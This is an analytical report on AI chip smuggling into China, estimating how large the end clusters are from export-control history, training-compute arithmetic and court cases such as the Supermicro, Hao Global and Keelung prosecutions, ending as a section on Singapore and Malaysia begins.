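# Smuggled AI chips: how large are the clusters they end up in, and what would pooling add?

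## The question, and how many chips a training run needs in one place

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced processors into China in violation of US export controls. Nearly all of these processors are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic behind large AI models. The United States began to bar their export to China in October 2022, and a smuggling trade has developed since. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, the chips move through front companies and resellers in third countries and are then sold fairly openly in China, where selling them is legal.

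Much of the public argument is about how many chips were smuggled in, but that total alone doesn't determine whether they can be used to train large models. A hundred thousand chips have the same computing capacity on paper whether they are in one building or spread across five hundred server rooms, but they need to be in one building for a big training run by ordinary methods.

### Two views of where the chips go

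On one view, resellers of smuggled chips get a few machines at a time and sell them to whoever pays, such as a university laboratory, a start-up or a regional cloud company. The data centres where the chips end up (the end sites) would then hold dozens or hundreds of chips each, too few to train a large model in a reasonable time. Training one would require linking sites through low-communication training, a family of methods for training one model across separate sites that rarely exchange data. If this view is right, these methods matter a great deal, because pooling would let small sites that are harmless on their own train a large model together.

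The other view is that smuggling is a wholesale trade. Large buyers place large orders through pass-through companies, which buy as the declared user and send the goods on. The chips end up in halls of several thousand or more, much like lawfully bought chips. On this view, the owner of such a hall can already train a model in the ordinary way. Pooling would add a second or third hall, which might be worth having but would not give the owner a new kind of capability.

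People on the two sides can agree about the total number of chips and even the size of a typical shipment, but they disagree about the distribution of end sites by size. Their views are less opposed than they look. Suppose a hundred sites hold 100 chips each and two sites hold 10,000 each. Then 98% of the sites are small, but two thirds of the chips are in the large ones. Sampling buyers would mostly turn up small sites, which fits the retail view, while tracing chips would more often lead to the large sites, which fits the wholesale view.

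### What the controls bar, and since when

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department put export controls on chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. The controls covered Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, and its successor, the H100, which was just reaching customers. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. These stayed lawful for about a year, until the department tightened the rule in October 2023 and dropped the connection test.

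Nvidia's next attempt was the H20, a chip with good memory but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That April, the department required a licence for the H20 too. It lifted the restriction in July 2025, but the Chinese government then began to restrict H20 imports.

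In January 2026 the United States eased its policy on the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and began to judge applications case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company.

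Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but it said in November that it had again stopped shipping them. By then, according to the same AsiaOne account, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

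A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extends licensing to shipments to several countries in Southeast Asia. Before it took effect, a Chinese company could generally rent controlled chips in a data centre abroad without anyone breaking US law, so Chinese use of a barred chip in Malaysia, for example, was not evidence of smuggling.

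This history matters because a chip photographed in a Chinese data centre or listed in a Chinese tender shows a breach of US law only if that model could not have arrived legally by the date of the photograph or tender.

| Chip | US position on shipment to China | What its presence in China proves |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Lawful from 2020 until the controls of 2022 | Little, unless the chip demonstrably left Nvidia after 2022 |
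| H800 | Lawful until October 2023 | Little, for the same reason |
| H100 | Off limits from October 2022 | Smuggling, almost certainly, up to the end of 2025; somewhat less certain since |
| H20 | Lawful from 2024, except between April and July 2025 | Next to nothing |
| H200 | Off limits until January 2026, then by licence | Smuggling, almost certainly, before the summer of 2026; nothing since then without the paperwork |
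| Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200) | Off limits throughout | Smuggling, at any date |

The H100 entry is less certain for 2026 because Nvidia described its licensed sales as "Hopper" products, a generation that includes both the H100 and the H200. The A100 is the hardest of the six to judge, because Chinese companies bought it lawfully for two years and can resell it among themselves for as long as it works. A second-hand A100 on a Chinese marketplace may have been sold legally every time. Reports about H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips in 2024 and 2025 do not have this problem, and most of the important evidence on smuggling concerns those chips in those years.

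### Servers, racks and why the links matter

Advanced chips are usually sold in servers, machines that each hold eight of them along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Servers slot into racks, which are metal cabinets with shared power and cooling. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 is a single machine that fills a whole rack. Its 72 Blackwell chips sit in 18 trays and are wired together so closely that software can treat them almost as one very large chip. A colocated cluster is a set of servers or racks in one data centre, joined by links fast enough for all the chips to train one model together.

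The links between chips matter because training runs in steps. In each step, the computer reads a batch of text, works out how each of the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) should change, and changes them before starting the next batch. When many chips share the work, each processes only its own slice of the batch, so at every step they must combine their proposed changes, called gradients, before any of them can go on. Large models also do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which fill 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 17 chips must hold a single copy between them and pass intermediate results back and forth many times within each step.

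Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long DeepSeek-V3's training run would take if sites exchanged full gradients at every step over a typical consumer upload line of 60 megabits per second. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. Each exchange would involve so much data that it would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

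Even on a faster line, such as the 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection used as an example in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, each exchange would take 72 minutes by the same calculation, and all the exchanges together would take about 32 years. The network ports on a single NVL72 rack together carry 28.8 terabits per second, which would cut each exchange to 1.5 seconds and the total to about four days. These figures are crude, since engineers compress the data and overlap communication with computation, but the gap is large enough to explain why developers put their chips in one place.

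For training purposes, an "end site" is everything on one fast network. That is usually a single data centre, but it may be a whole campus if a company has several halls there. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model across several neighbouring buildings. Epoch AI argues, against the conventional wisdom, that a large run doesn't need one contiguous site if the owner can lay dedicated fibre between sites.

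### Consignment, scheme and end site

Reports about smuggling give numbers of chips, and the numbers refer to at least three different things.

A consignment is one shipment, which a customs officer might open, or one sale, which a reseller would call an order. One vendor told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, which is about 25 to 40 servers. Epoch AI uses this detail in its estimate of the market.

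A scheme is everything that one group of people or companies moved, often over a year or more. Prosecutors tend to add up the whole scheme, because the total value affects how serious the offence is. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases ranges from six chips, handled by a student, to roughly 80,000, in a case involving several employees of the American server maker Supermicro.

An end site is the data centre where the chips finally run. Its size is the only one of the three that matters directly for training, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to see. A prosecutor proving an illegal export has to show what left and that it was bound for China, but not which data centre the servers went to.

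The size of a consignment or a smuggling scheme doesn't directly show how large the end site is. A company that receives 250 chips a month and keeps them in one hall has 3,000 after a year and 9,000 after three, though each invoice looks like a small deal. If a scheme sells 80,000 chips to 200 buyers in equal lots, each buyer gets only 400. So a report of many small orders is weaker support for the retail view than it first appears, and an indictment for billions of dollars is weaker support for the wholesale view.

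When one buyer orders 2,000 chips at once, the chips probably go to one place, since few customers would pay a black-market premium for a bulk order and then split it up. A reseller buying for stock would be an exception. If the buyer is also the user, the size of a large consignment is therefore a rough minimum for the size of the site where the chips end up, though the site could be larger.

A count of chips by company or by data centre also doesn't show how many someone can use to train one model. A company may own four sites that are not on a common network, and a data centre may house the servers of twenty unrelated tenants. The same caution applies to the internet companies that each obtained about 10,000 licensed H200s in 2026, because the reports give a number per company but no locations.

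### The arithmetic of a training run

How many chips in one place are enough? AI researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into it, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A single multiplication identifies how much a given cluster can deliver:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

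Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. For the H100 it is 989 teraFLOP per second, or 989 trillion operations per second, at the 16-bit precision that has been standard for training. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a real run reaches. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, so 40% is a good result on a well-run cluster. A reasonable run length is 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, since developers rarely like to tie up a cluster for much longer while methods improve.

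One H100 then delivers 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand deliver about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten thousand about 3 × 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time takes about 32,500 H100s.

The table reverses the calculation and gives the number of H100s needed to match the training compute of some well-known models in a 90-day run. The developers may have used a different number or type of chip.

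| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12,400 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,500 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 |

The figures are not equally reliable. Those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama are calculated from parameter and token counts that the developers published, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI and xAI have not published theirs, so the figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are outside estimates by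 Epoch AI. The Grok 4 figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ comes from Epoch AI's remark that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would be a hundred times larger.

Llama also provides a check on the formula. Meta said it trained the model on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives a training time of about 70 days, close to the two to three months that the chip-hours in Meta's documentation imply.

Changing the assumptions changes the answers by about a factor of two. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation, at which 10²⁶ FLOP takes 43,000 chips instead of 32,500. Training at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for much of its run, doubles the H100's peak speed and could in the best case halve the number of chips. Allowing more time reduces the number of chips needed the most. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and could match GPT-4's training compute in about 20 months,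 but a single eight-chip server would need 33 years to train DeepSeek-V3.

### How large is large in late 2026

Most of the models in the table are old. GPT-4 came out more than three and a half years ago and DeepSeek-V3 two years ago, and both are far behind the current best. The number of chips needed in one place has since grown for the very largest runs, but the growth is slower than many outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier.

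Anthropic's wording leaves some room for interpretation. A forum poster, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted the company as adding that many of the models used "considerably less" and clarifying that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's biggest models having used more than 10²⁶, and guessed that its mid-sized Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. That is one well-informed person's guess, but it is fairly close to the 32,500 that the formula gives for 10²⁶.

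If 10²⁶ FLOP was enough to train a frontier model in 2026, as the disclosure suggests, then a cluster of about 30,000 H100s was enough hardware, which is within the range of the largest alleged smuggling schemes. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and an outsider with the same chips would not have the same algorithms. As those methods spread, though, reaching a given level of ability takes fewer chips.

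A single training run uses only some of the chips a developer needs. The developer also runs experiments, trains models that fail, and serves the finished product to customers. Much of that work can run on separate small clusters without any loss, which is one reason a Chinese company might be content to buy smuggled servers in small lots and not link them.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest lawful data centre in December 2025, Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, and is used to add up chips of different kinds.) The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If that pace held through 2026, the record is now somewhere near a million. Running 300,000 H100s for ninety days would come to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips is tiny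 by comparison, but it could still have trained GPT-4 in about two months.

This is why "too small to train on" has no single meaning. The thresholds in the rules and recommendations below differ by a factor of more than forty. The American rule of November 2026 counts computing power as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In its support for California's law on frontier AI, Anthropic treated 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation, which would take 32,500 H100s 90 days. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, as IT之家 reported, which would take 3,250 H100s the same time.

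### Three bands

For sorting the evidence, three bands of end-site size are enough. All of them count H100-equivalents on one fast network.

A site with **fewer than 1,000 chips** delivers less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. It can serve finished models to users, adapt an existing model to a new purpose, or train a small one from scratch. A site near 1,000 chips already counts as significant under the American rule. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1,000 chips need about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, which many ordinary commercial data centres can supply.

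**Sites with 1,000 to 10,000 chips** can supply training compute ranging from that of DeepSeek-V3 to somewhat more than that of GPT-4. Their owners can train large, useful models with ordinary methods, but can't match the training compute of the leading models of 2026. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls within this range.

With **above 10,000 chips**, the owner can match Llama 3.1-405B given a little extra time. With about 32,500, it can reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a level most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. Even so, a 10,000-chip cluster is a thirtieth the size of the biggest American site of a year ago.

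Which band a case falls in depends on the type of chip as well as the number, because chips are converted to H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's list, 400 smuggled A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents, while a single B200 counts as about two and a half. A hall with 5,000 B200s therefore belongs in the top band, while a hall with 10,000 A100s belongs in the lower half of the middle band. News reports usually give unconverted chip counts, and the older reports mostly concern the weaker chips.

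By these bands, a site of 800 chips is too small for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's. Ten such sites, if they could work together without loss, would have 8,000 chips, enough for a run slightly larger than GPT-4's. Adding the same ten sites to a hall that already has 30,000 chips would increase its owner's total by about a quarter.

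## What prosecutions in the United States and Taiwan show about shipment sizes

Court records contain the most exact figures on smuggled chips. Prosecutors list servers, circuit boards and payments in their filings, but they usually trace the chips only as far as a border or a Chinese trading company, not to a data centre.

The six cases below are at different legal stages, which affects how reliable their numbers are. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account. An indictment is a formal accusation, which in the United States comes from a grand jury. Both contain only allegations, whereas a guilty plea establishes the facts that the defendant admits.

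### Lots of a few hundred chips

In Florida, prosecutors accused four men of buying Nvidia chips for China through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal. Gerut (2025) reported in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* that the men allegedly found customers in China before placing orders. Two shipments totaling 400 A100s reached China from October 2024 to January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the next two, which held ten H100-equipped Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines and 50 H200s.

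Those 400 A100s had the computing power of about 126 H100s. If each of the ten machines held the usual eight chips, agents stopped 130 chips, which had slightly more computing power in total than the 400 that got through. Either group of chips would suit a university department. Even if one customer had received everything, its site would have had far less computing power than 1,000 H100s. The customers remain unnamed, and the charges date from November 2025.

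ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, shipped more often. In an August 2025 complaint against the two people who ran it, prosecutors described more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and payments from Hong Kong and mainland China. One Chinese company paid $1 million in January 2024, enough for roughly 30 H100s. The prosecutors' announcement did not give the total number of chips or name the buyer. Export papers would not have revealed the final destination. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), they looked valid when the goods left because neither Singapore nor Malaysia required a licence at the time.

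The Taiwanese case involves much more powerful chips. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over 130 servers with B300s, a Blackwell chip about as fast as the B200. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), which reports eight defendants rather than nine, lists three transactions of 2, 64 and 64 servers.

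The prosecutors traced 74 servers to China, of which 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The other 56 never left Taiwan. These figures are consistent with the transaction figures if the first two transactions, totaling 66 servers, arrived in full and only eight servers from the third reached China.

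Sixty-four servers hold 512 chips. Each chip equals about 2.5 H100s in computing power, so one of these orders supplies about 1,280 H100-equivalents and could lift a site out of the smallest band. When the A100 was the current chip, the same computing power would have taken about 500 servers. Small shipments have therefore become much more useful for training, and a seizure report that gives only the number of servers doesn't show this.

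The buyers also did not keep their orders small to avoid attention. Under the sales rules that the Associated Press quotes from the prosecutors' document, company staff must inspect the customer's premises for any order above eight high-end servers. Two of the three transactions were eight times that size. But there was more than one Chinese buyer, and the prosecutors named none of them. The charges include forgery and breach of trust, neither of which requires proof of where in China a server ended up.

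### Orders for thousands

Operation Gatekeeper was a federal investigation in Texas into a ring that, according to prosecutors, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over eight months from October 2024. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, reconstructed the scheme from court documents. The ring did most of its buying through Hao Global, a Houston shell company whose owner, Alan Hao Hsu, agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo. Hsu has pleaded guilty. Two other men, who prosecutors say handled relabelling and inspection, pleaded not guilty.

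Hao Global's first purchase was 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that carry eight chips each, for $10.8 million. These 480 chips flew from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong in late 2024. The buyer was a Shenzhen company whose name does not appear in the court documents.

The second order was five times larger. It covered 300 boards, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for $55.6 million. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to divide it into three transactions. The first lot of 32 boards reached Atlanta in February 2025, where Commerce Department agents detained it. It held 256 chips, about a tenth of the 2,400 ordered, so someone who saw only that lot would have thought the customer was small. Of all the cases, this one shows most clearly how a seizure can understate demand.

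After Atlanta, the ring switched to warehouses around New York. Investigators found five deliveries of Nvidia chips there, and some of the goods probably reached China through Canada before agents emptied a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. The share of the 7,000 chips that reached China is unclear. If all of them had gone into one cluster, they would have matched GPT-4's training compute in about 90 days. But agents intercepted some of the goods, and at least two Chinese companies were paying, so the rest may have been split up.

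The court documents identify the buyer behind the second order as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. The Wire China used a website registration and a supplier's filings to link it to Shengda, a Shenzhen firm that arranges logistics for data centres. The only buyer named in the case is therefore an intermediary. When the ring tried to recover the missing goods, it turned to staff of Beijing Asiacom, a data-centre contractor whose clients include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. This suggests that the people near the end of the chain built data centres, which fits large customers a little better than a street-market trade, but it doesn't show that any of Asiacom's clients received the chips.

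Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this kind were unlikely to supply clusters of 100,000 or a million chips for frontier development. Heim said the smuggled quantities could still serve research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Heim is surely right about clusters of 100,000, but a cluster can be useful with far fewer chips. About a third as many H100s would have been enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

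The case of Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English involved larger single orders than Gatekeeper, but no chips were shipped. The complaints of March 2026 describe an order of about $170 million in October 2023 for 750 servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, 600 of the servers contained controlled chips. At eight per server, that is 4,800 chips, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about three weeks. English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. The chipmaker then could not verify the Thai customer, and the sale collapsed.

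A second attempt followed in April 2024, but sources differ on its size by a factor of eight. The Justice Department described an order for 500 servers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, which draws on the charging document, reports 500 H100 chips, or about 63 servers. One of the two probably confused chips with servers, an easy mistake that can move a case from one size band to another.

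The $20 million down payment shows that someone was willing to risk a large sum on a bulk purchase as early as the winter of 2023–24. The source of the money is less clear. In a draft message to possible partners, Kelly wrote of "a few customers in China", so the 4,800 chips may have been for several buyers. All three defendants are presumed innocent.

### The Supermicro case

The remaining case is larger than all the others combined. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant and has presented itself as a victim of the scheme.

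The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a supply chain that began with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") what to order from Supermicro. Company-1 declared itself the user, took delivery and sent the servers on to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States allegedly went to China.

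The trade grew fast. In the quarter ending in June 2024, Company-1 was already Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer, with revenue of $99.7 million, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. A year later, the alleged diversions over just a few weeks totaled five times that amount.

A customer of this size needs a large building to house its servers. Supermicro's compliance staff evidently recognised this, and they put holds on shipments and began audits as the purchases grew. Chang then allegedly helped produce false lease agreements so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. In August 2025 the auditors recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors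 allege that they were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

Sun has since pleaded guilty. According to EconoTimes, the plea agreement is dated 12 November 2026, covers four counts and requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive.

### Turning dollars into chips

Prosecutors gave the size of the Supermicro scheme in dollars, so its size in chips depends on the price. Epoch AI put the scheme at roughly 80,000 chips, which implies:

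**$2.5 billion ÷ 80,000 chips = $31,250 per chip, or $250,000 per eight-chip server**

At that price, the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 held:

**$510 million ÷ $31,250 = about 16,300 chips, in about 2,040 servers**

Prices in other cases support about $31,000 as a reasonable figure for an H100 or H200 in a complete server. CRN's account of the Zheng case includes a purchase order for 232 servers totaling $61,788,560, or about $266,000 per server and $33,300 per chip. Hao Global paid only $22,500 to $23,200 per chip, but it was buying bare boards without the processors, memory and casing of a full server.

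The estimate is less safe for Blackwell chips. The $510 million lot included B200 as well as H200 servers, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* (2026), and B200s cost more. In the extreme case where every server had B200s and each chip cost $50,000, the lot would contain only 10,200 chips. But a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so their computing power would be about 25,500 H100-equivalents. The mixture of models therefore makes the number of chips uncertain by more than a third, but 16,000 H100-equivalents is, if anything, a low estimate of their computing power.

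The 2,107 servers counted in the audit would hold 16,856 chips at eight each, within 4% of the figure from the dollar value. The match may be a coincidence, because Company-1 bought about 10,000 servers in total by the same arithmetic and the auditors could have been counting machines from any part of the two years. Still, the count makes it hard to believe that the dollar value reflects a small number of servers at inflated prices.

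One official statement suggests a smaller scheme. In the Department of Justice's national press release, an FBI official accused the defendants of diverting "hundreds of servers". The New York prosecutors' version, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China*, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead. Hundreds of servers can't account for $510 million, let alone $2.5 billion, unless each cost far more than any eight-chip machine. Both releases also refer to "thousands" of replicas, which fits the higher figures.

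Prosecutors say $510 million worth was unlawfully diverted in those weeks, while the $2.5 billion is everything that Company-1 bought. They portray the whole business as a front, and Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips is based on that view, but some servers may have been sold lawfully or stayed in Southeast Asia. It is safer to treat 16,000 chips as the quantity alleged to have reached China and 80,000 as the upper end.

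| Case | Chips ordered or bought | Alleged or admitted to have reached China | Buyer in the public record | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | about 530 | 400 A100s | Unnamed customers | Four men charged, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | No total published | More than 20 shipments abroad | Unnamed company | Complaint, August 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 1,040 B300s | 592 B300s | Several, unnamed | Indictment, August 2026 |
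| Hao Global, Texas | more than 7,000 H100s and H200s | 480 H100s, and probably more | Unnamed Shenzhen firm; Fortune Global | One guilty plea, two pleas of not guilty |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 4,800, then 500 or 4,000 | None | Unnamed customers | Complaints, March 2026 |
| Supermicro | up to about 80,000 | about 16,000 in a few weeks | Megaspeed and its customers | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, two fugitives |

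### Megaspeed and its customers

The March indictment did not name the buyers. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced it with a superseding indictment, which charges Liaw, Chang and a new defendant, Shuwei Shao. The heading of the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026) includes the words "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company under investigation in both countries.

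Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and helped arrange their shipment to China, as Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. The recipients allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, which Scribner did not name. Prosecutors also say that Shao placed orders through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). Shao is a fugitive, like Chang.

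This gives some support to the wholesale view. A cloud company rents out computing power, so it has good reason to put servers together in large halls. A conglomerate can afford thousands of chips at once. Both are very different from a start-up or university laboratory that buys three machines from a reseller.

But the charges still describe several buyers. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an FBI official who spoke of servers for "Megaspeed and other customers in China", and describes a network of third-party brokers between Company-1 and the users. Megaspeed might have run the servers for one large client or resold them to thirty small ones. A conglomerate may have dozens of subsidiaries, each with its own server room.

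The size of the resulting clusters depends on how many buyers shared the chips. If the 16,300 chips delivered in spring 2025 all went to a single hall, they would form a cluster well above the 10,000 line. Five equal buyers would have about 3,300 each, enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a month. To keep every site under 1,000 chips, the brokers would have needed at least 17 destinations for those few weeks of deliveries alone, and more than 80 for the whole $2.5 billion.

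China has so many AI companies that the servers could have gone to eighty small buyers. A vendor who sells 200 or 300 chips at a time would sell 80,000 in about 300 orders. But the defendants allegedly discussed with the brokers how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to send them. This suggests they were buying to fill known orders, and it would be an awkward way to supply hundreds of walk-in customers. For a good part of these servers, the most likely outcome seems to be the middle band, with some sites in the low thousands. This is a judgement from how the trade seems to work, because no filing lists the deliveries.

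An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because Nvidia provides no support or repairs for them. Lack of support must matter more for a cluster of thousands of machines than for a few. But Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this claim, and if the Supermicro allegations are even roughly true, buyers in China paid half a billion dollars in a few weeks for servers that came without Nvidia's support or repairs.

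### How far court records can go

Most of the defendants are brokers and sellers whom American or Taiwanese police can reach, unlike the people at the Chinese end of each deal. Prosecutors also don't have to find the data centre. This helps explain why buyers appear as "a company in Shenzhen" and why the most specific name in the Gatekeeper case is that of a logistics firm. The filings mention small end sites almost as rarely as large ones, so the absence of a large site from them is weak evidence that none exists.

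The cases are also a skewed sample of smuggling, and they could make the typical shipment look either larger or smaller than it is. Large orders attract scrutiny. Supermicro's compliance staff began their audits because Company-1 was buying so much, and the 750-server order failed when Nvidia looked for the customer. If size leads to detection, undetected schemes are smaller on average. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists, often traders with a legitimate business who notice the profit in GPUs. Most of them will never be prosecuted.

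On the other hand, three of the five American cases involve small companies that bought their chips inside the United States, where, as Heim pointed out, law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore. A pass-through company abroad that orders directly from a manufacturer leaves less for American agents to find. Prosecutors may therefore have caught retail purchases more reliably than wholesale ones. Which schemes came to light also depended partly on chance, since an anonymous email led to the Zheng case and a tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse.

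Counting only successful deliveries also understates how many chips Chinese buyers try to buy at a time. The consignments shown to have arrived were fairly small, with about 200 chips in each of the Florida shipments, 480 in the first Hao Global purchase and perhaps 500 in the main Taiwanese one. Several buyers had tried to buy thousands, but the orders for 2,400 and 4,800 chips failed. Only the Supermicro scheme successfully delivered chips on a larger scale, and it allegedly involved a co-founder of the manufacturer.

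Defence lawyers have not yet challenged most of these numbers in court. EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions and found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Hsu's and Sun's guilty pleas are strong evidence that the Texas and Supermicro schemes existed, but they don't establish every figure in the charges.

The Supermicro case may produce better evidence about where the servers ended up. Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted messages to discuss "the locations in China where those servers were to be shipped", so investigators apparently have at least some of the addresses. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Sun must testify if the government asks.

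## What investigations in Singapore and Malaysia show

Several of the American cases involve chips shipped through Southeast Asia, a stage that investigators in Singapore and Malaysia are better placed to follow. They have uncovered a series of 41 fairly small sales and are looking into one importer that bought more than 130,000 chips.

### Why the chips pass through these two countries

Companies from around the world keep regional offices in Singapore, where they sign contracts and pay invoices. Malaysia has the land and power for large data centres, many of them in Johor, the state facing Singapore. A Singapore company's order for a few hundred servers to use in Malaysia is therefore unremarkable, and a smuggler's order looks much the same.

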